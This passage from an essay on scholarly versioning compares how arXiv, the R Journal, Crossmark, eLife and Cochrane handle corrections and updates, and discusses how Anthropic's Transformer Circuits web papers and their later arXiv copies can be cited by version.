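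1. The author uploads the full text of the new version.
2. In a public comments field, the author states what has changed, for example that the new version corrects typos.
3. arXiv raises the version number by one, adds the date, and shows the new text to anyone who looks up the paper without giving a version number.
4. The old text stays available through the paper's submission history. Anyone can cite it by adding its number, such as v1, to the paper's identifier.

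Until arXiv announces a paper, the author can fix mistakes without creating a new version. After that, any change needs a new version, even one to the comments field, unless it is to the journal reference, DOI or report number. *To replace an article* explains that a change made under an old version number would carry the old date, so authors could backdate their changes. Under this rule, readers would know when Elhage and colleagues corrected their diagram.

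The second step is the weakest. arXiv asks authors for a reason and warns them that readers of an unexplained replacement usually assume the worst, but some authors may still write nothing useful. Readers then have to compare the two texts themselves, since the version number shows only their order. Authors may use versions for errata, translations, and longer or shorter editions. Someone who makes several attempts at a famous proof may post them all as versions of one paper, even if the content changes entirely. A citation without a version number could then lead to a different proof from the one cited.

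arXiv also isn't built for constant revision. It asks authors to replace a paper no more than once a week, and it leaves revisions after the fifth version out of its daily emails.

Authors can withdraw a paper they no longer stand by, but they can't delete it. As *Withdrawing an article* explains, they must give a public reason, and arXiv then creates a new version that shows this reason and has no text to download. The earlier versions remain readable under a banner about the withdrawal. The withdrawal gets the next version number, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for an improved version because it has no text.

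### Which changes need a notice?

On arXiv, a corrected comma and a corrected theorem both produce a new version. The R Journal, which publishes articles about the programming language R, has different procedures for different kinds of change and describes them in *Post-publication changes*.

*Cosmetic* changes include fixing a typo, a broken link or an author's affiliation. The corresponding author or an editor makes the change in a single GitHub *commit*, a saved edit with a message attached. The message must describe the change and the reason for it. At least one other member of the editorial team must approve the change, but the journal doesn't publish a notice.

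All other changes go to the editors, who decide what kind of change it is:

| Kind of change | Example | What readers get |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A missing reference or an updated dataset | A described commit, without a notice |
| Erratum | A typesetting mistake by the publisher | A notice on the article's page with the exact changes, and a listing in a later issue |
| Corrigendum | A mistake in the authors' data analysis | The same as for an erratum |
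| Addendum | New data that leave the conclusions unchanged | The same as for an erratum |
| Expression of concern | Suspected misconduct that the editors are investigating | A notice that the editors update as they learn more |
| Retraction | Flaws that invalidate the work | A notice, and a listing in a later issue |

At the R Journal, one commit would have been enough to fix the affiliation error in *Scholarly Context Adrift*. The missing square root sign in Anthropic's January 2025 update would need a corrigendum, because it changes what the formula means. But it looks like a typo, and a busy author might treat it as one. A second person could catch that kind of mistake.

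The "minor" category seems too broad, because it includes updated datasets. If researchers rerun an article's code on the new data and get different numbers, they may have to search the GitHub history to find out why.

### Reaching people who already have a copy

Someone who reads a PDF they saved last year won't see a new arXiv version or a GitHub commit. *Crossmark* is a button that such readers can click to check for updates. It belongs to Crossref, an organisation through which publishers register DOIs. According to Crossref's *Participating in Crossmark*, the process works as follows:

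1. The publisher puts the button on the web page and in the PDF of every article, because it can't know which articles will need correcting. The link behind the button in the PDF contains the article's DOI and the date of the last major version.
2. If the publisher later makes a significant correction, it issues a notice with its own DOI and registers it as one of 12 types of update, such as a correction, a retraction or a new version.
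3. The publisher includes the original article's DOI in the record for the notice, and Crossref links the two.
4. A reader who clicks the button in the old PDF can see that the article has an update.

A publisher can fix a spelling mistake without telling Crossref. For significant changes, Crossref advises against replacing the text under the same DOI. In *Registering updates*, it asks how readers could then tell what had changed since they downloaded their copy, or cite one version rather than the other.

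Crossmark can reach people who hold old copies, but only if the publisher takes part and the reader clicks. Crossref's *Putting content in context* (2019) spot-checked 15 articles from the publisher PLOS and found that most got a little over 20 clicks on the Crossmark button a month, however many people had viewed the page. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that most readers ignore the button. Crossref dropped its fees for the service in 2020, yet its *Crossmark community consultation* (2024) reported that only a minority of members used it. Some of the people consulted wanted a logo that changes colour, shape or size when an article has an update, so that readers would notice without clicking. Others were proud of never having published a correction or retraction, an attitude that Crossmark can do little to change.

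### Articles that authors plan to revise

Since 2023, the life sciences journal *eLife* has published articles before their authors respond to the reviewers. eLife's *What is a Reviewed Preprint?* describes the process. The journal publishes each article with its reviews and a short assessment of how important the findings are and how strong the evidence is. If the authors choose to revise the article, eLife publishes the new version with an updated assessment and keeps the old versions in a log. Readers can cite each version, and a shared DOI connects the versions. The authors can end the process at any time by declaring a version of record.

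eLife can't reject an article after reviewing it, so authors could ignore the reviews. Few seem to. Adamson, in *The eLife Model*, analysed 2,051 articles that had reached a version of record, and found that the authors of only 3.6% had made no revisions. The rating for strength of evidence rose for 43.8% of the articles, stayed the same for 53.7% and fell for 2.4%. Of the 41 articles that reviewers had first rated "inadequate", 33 improved.

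These figures probably overstate how well the model works. Adamson, who works for eLife, left out 516 articles whose authors had not declared a version of record by the end of 2025, and authors who never revised may be more common in that group. The editors and reviewers who asked for the changes also rated the results.

Clarivate, which calculates journals' impact factors (measures of how often researchers cite each journal), announced in late 2024 that eLife would lose its own because of its new publishing model. In eLife's *Scientific Publishing* (2026), the editors report that submissions fell as a result, and that the journal reviewed and published 84 articles a month in 2025, down from 143 in 2024.

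Revision at eLife also ends with a version of record, which eLife says appears an average of 279 days after submission. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, has tried to keep articles current for longer. A *systematic review* collects and weighs the studies on a question. In a *living systematic review*, the reviewers keep searching for new studies, perhaps every month, and quickly add what they find. In *Chapter IV* of Cochrane's handbook, Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) tell authors who update a review to say in the abstract that the new version replaces an earlier one, and to report any changes in scope or methods.

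Many authors couldn't keep their living reviews up to date. De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked 25 living reviews in June 2023. Thirteen had no updates, and only four had more than one. The researchers also found 119 potentially relevant trials that 16 reviews of treatment or prevention did not yet cover, about as many as the 118 they did. Two of the three researchers had helped write Cochrane's guidance on living reviews and all three support the idea, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems.

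Cochrane caused some of the delay. It published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. Authors also lost funding and went back to their normal work. One told the researchers that her review needed no more updates but she had no way to show this, so "nobody knows what we are thinking".

The problem extends beyond Cochrane and the pandemic. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* describes a survey of 76 living reviews with a median of two versions each. Among those with a planned schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. None had a notice that the authors had stopped updating.

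Correcting an error takes less work than continually searching for new studies, so these figures are weak evidence of how well authors would handle errors in a living article. But readers face the same uncertainty. If a page on the Transformer Circuits thread hasn't changed for three years, it may still be right, or its authors may have stopped checking it. A line giving the date they last checked would help.

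### The thread's papers on arXiv

Several of the thread's papers now also have fixed copies. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own internal states, reached arXiv in January 2026, three months after the web article. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), was also on arXiv that month. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), followed in May 2026, two years after it appeared on the web. Anthropic doesn't seem to have given a reason for posting these copies, but they let people cite a numbered version.

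*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes how Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The arXiv copy adds an abstract, section numbers, numbered references and a link to the "HTML version", but its opening sections otherwise closely match the web text. It still begins with "Eight months ago" and has the date 21 May 2024 under the title.

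Some of the evidence doesn't fit in a fixed file. For each feature, Templeton and colleagues print examples chosen from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly, which tend to make the feature look clear. On the web page, readers can click a feature's ID to see a larger, random sample. The arXiv copy keeps the sentence about clicking but doesn't show the samples alongside the printed examples. Readers who want to check whether those examples are typical still need material outside the fixed text.

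The arXiv copy also came late. Someone who cited the paper in 2024 had read the web page, and the first arXiv version can't show whether Anthropic changed that page over the next two years.

A correction to the web page or the arXiv copy doesn't automatically appear in the other. If Anthropic corrects the web page, somebody also has to upload a new version to arXiv. Otherwise, arXiv readers will keep seeing the error unless they follow the link to the web page and notice the difference.

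In the arXiv copy of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, the authors ask readers to cite the web article. Their suggested citation gives the year and web address but no version number or arXiv identifier. A researcher who reads the fixed arXiv text and follows this request will send their own readers to a web page that can change.

### One error under four arrangements

Suppose an article contains a diagram with two labels swapped. A researcher cites the diagram in April, and the authors report the error in May. The table shows what three people would find in June: a new reader, the researcher who cited the diagram, and a critic who wants to prove what it originally showed.

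| Arrangement | New reader | Earlier citer | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal notice | The old diagram, plus the notice if a link or Crossmark leads to it | The diagram they cited, and perhaps the notice | The old diagram and a public notice of the error |
| arXiv version | The corrected diagram, and a reason if the authors gave one | The old diagram if they cited v1, otherwise the new one | Both diagrams, with dates |
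| Living page with a note | The corrected diagram and the note | The corrected diagram, and a note on why it differs | The authors' description of the error, but the old diagram only if somebody saved it |
| Living page with full version history | The corrected diagram, and the change if they open the history | The old diagram, if they cited a version or date | Both diagrams, with dates |

The last arrangement works best if the page also has a note. Readers of an old version need a warning too. *Article versioning*, from the publisher F1000, explains that people can cite each version of its articles separately, and that anyone who opens an older version sees a message that a newer one exists.

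If a living page has no version history, researchers who cite it can make up for some of what is missing by recording which text they read:

> Templeton, A., Conerly, T. and colleagues. *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. Transformer Circuits Thread, 21 May 2024. Web text as read on 4 December 2026. Archived copy: (address of the saved page).

For the arXiv copy, "arXiv, version 1" would replace the last two items. For the web version, the date alone may not be enough, because some correction notes, like the one about the square root sign, are undated. A copy saved in a public web archive that day would show which text the researchers read.
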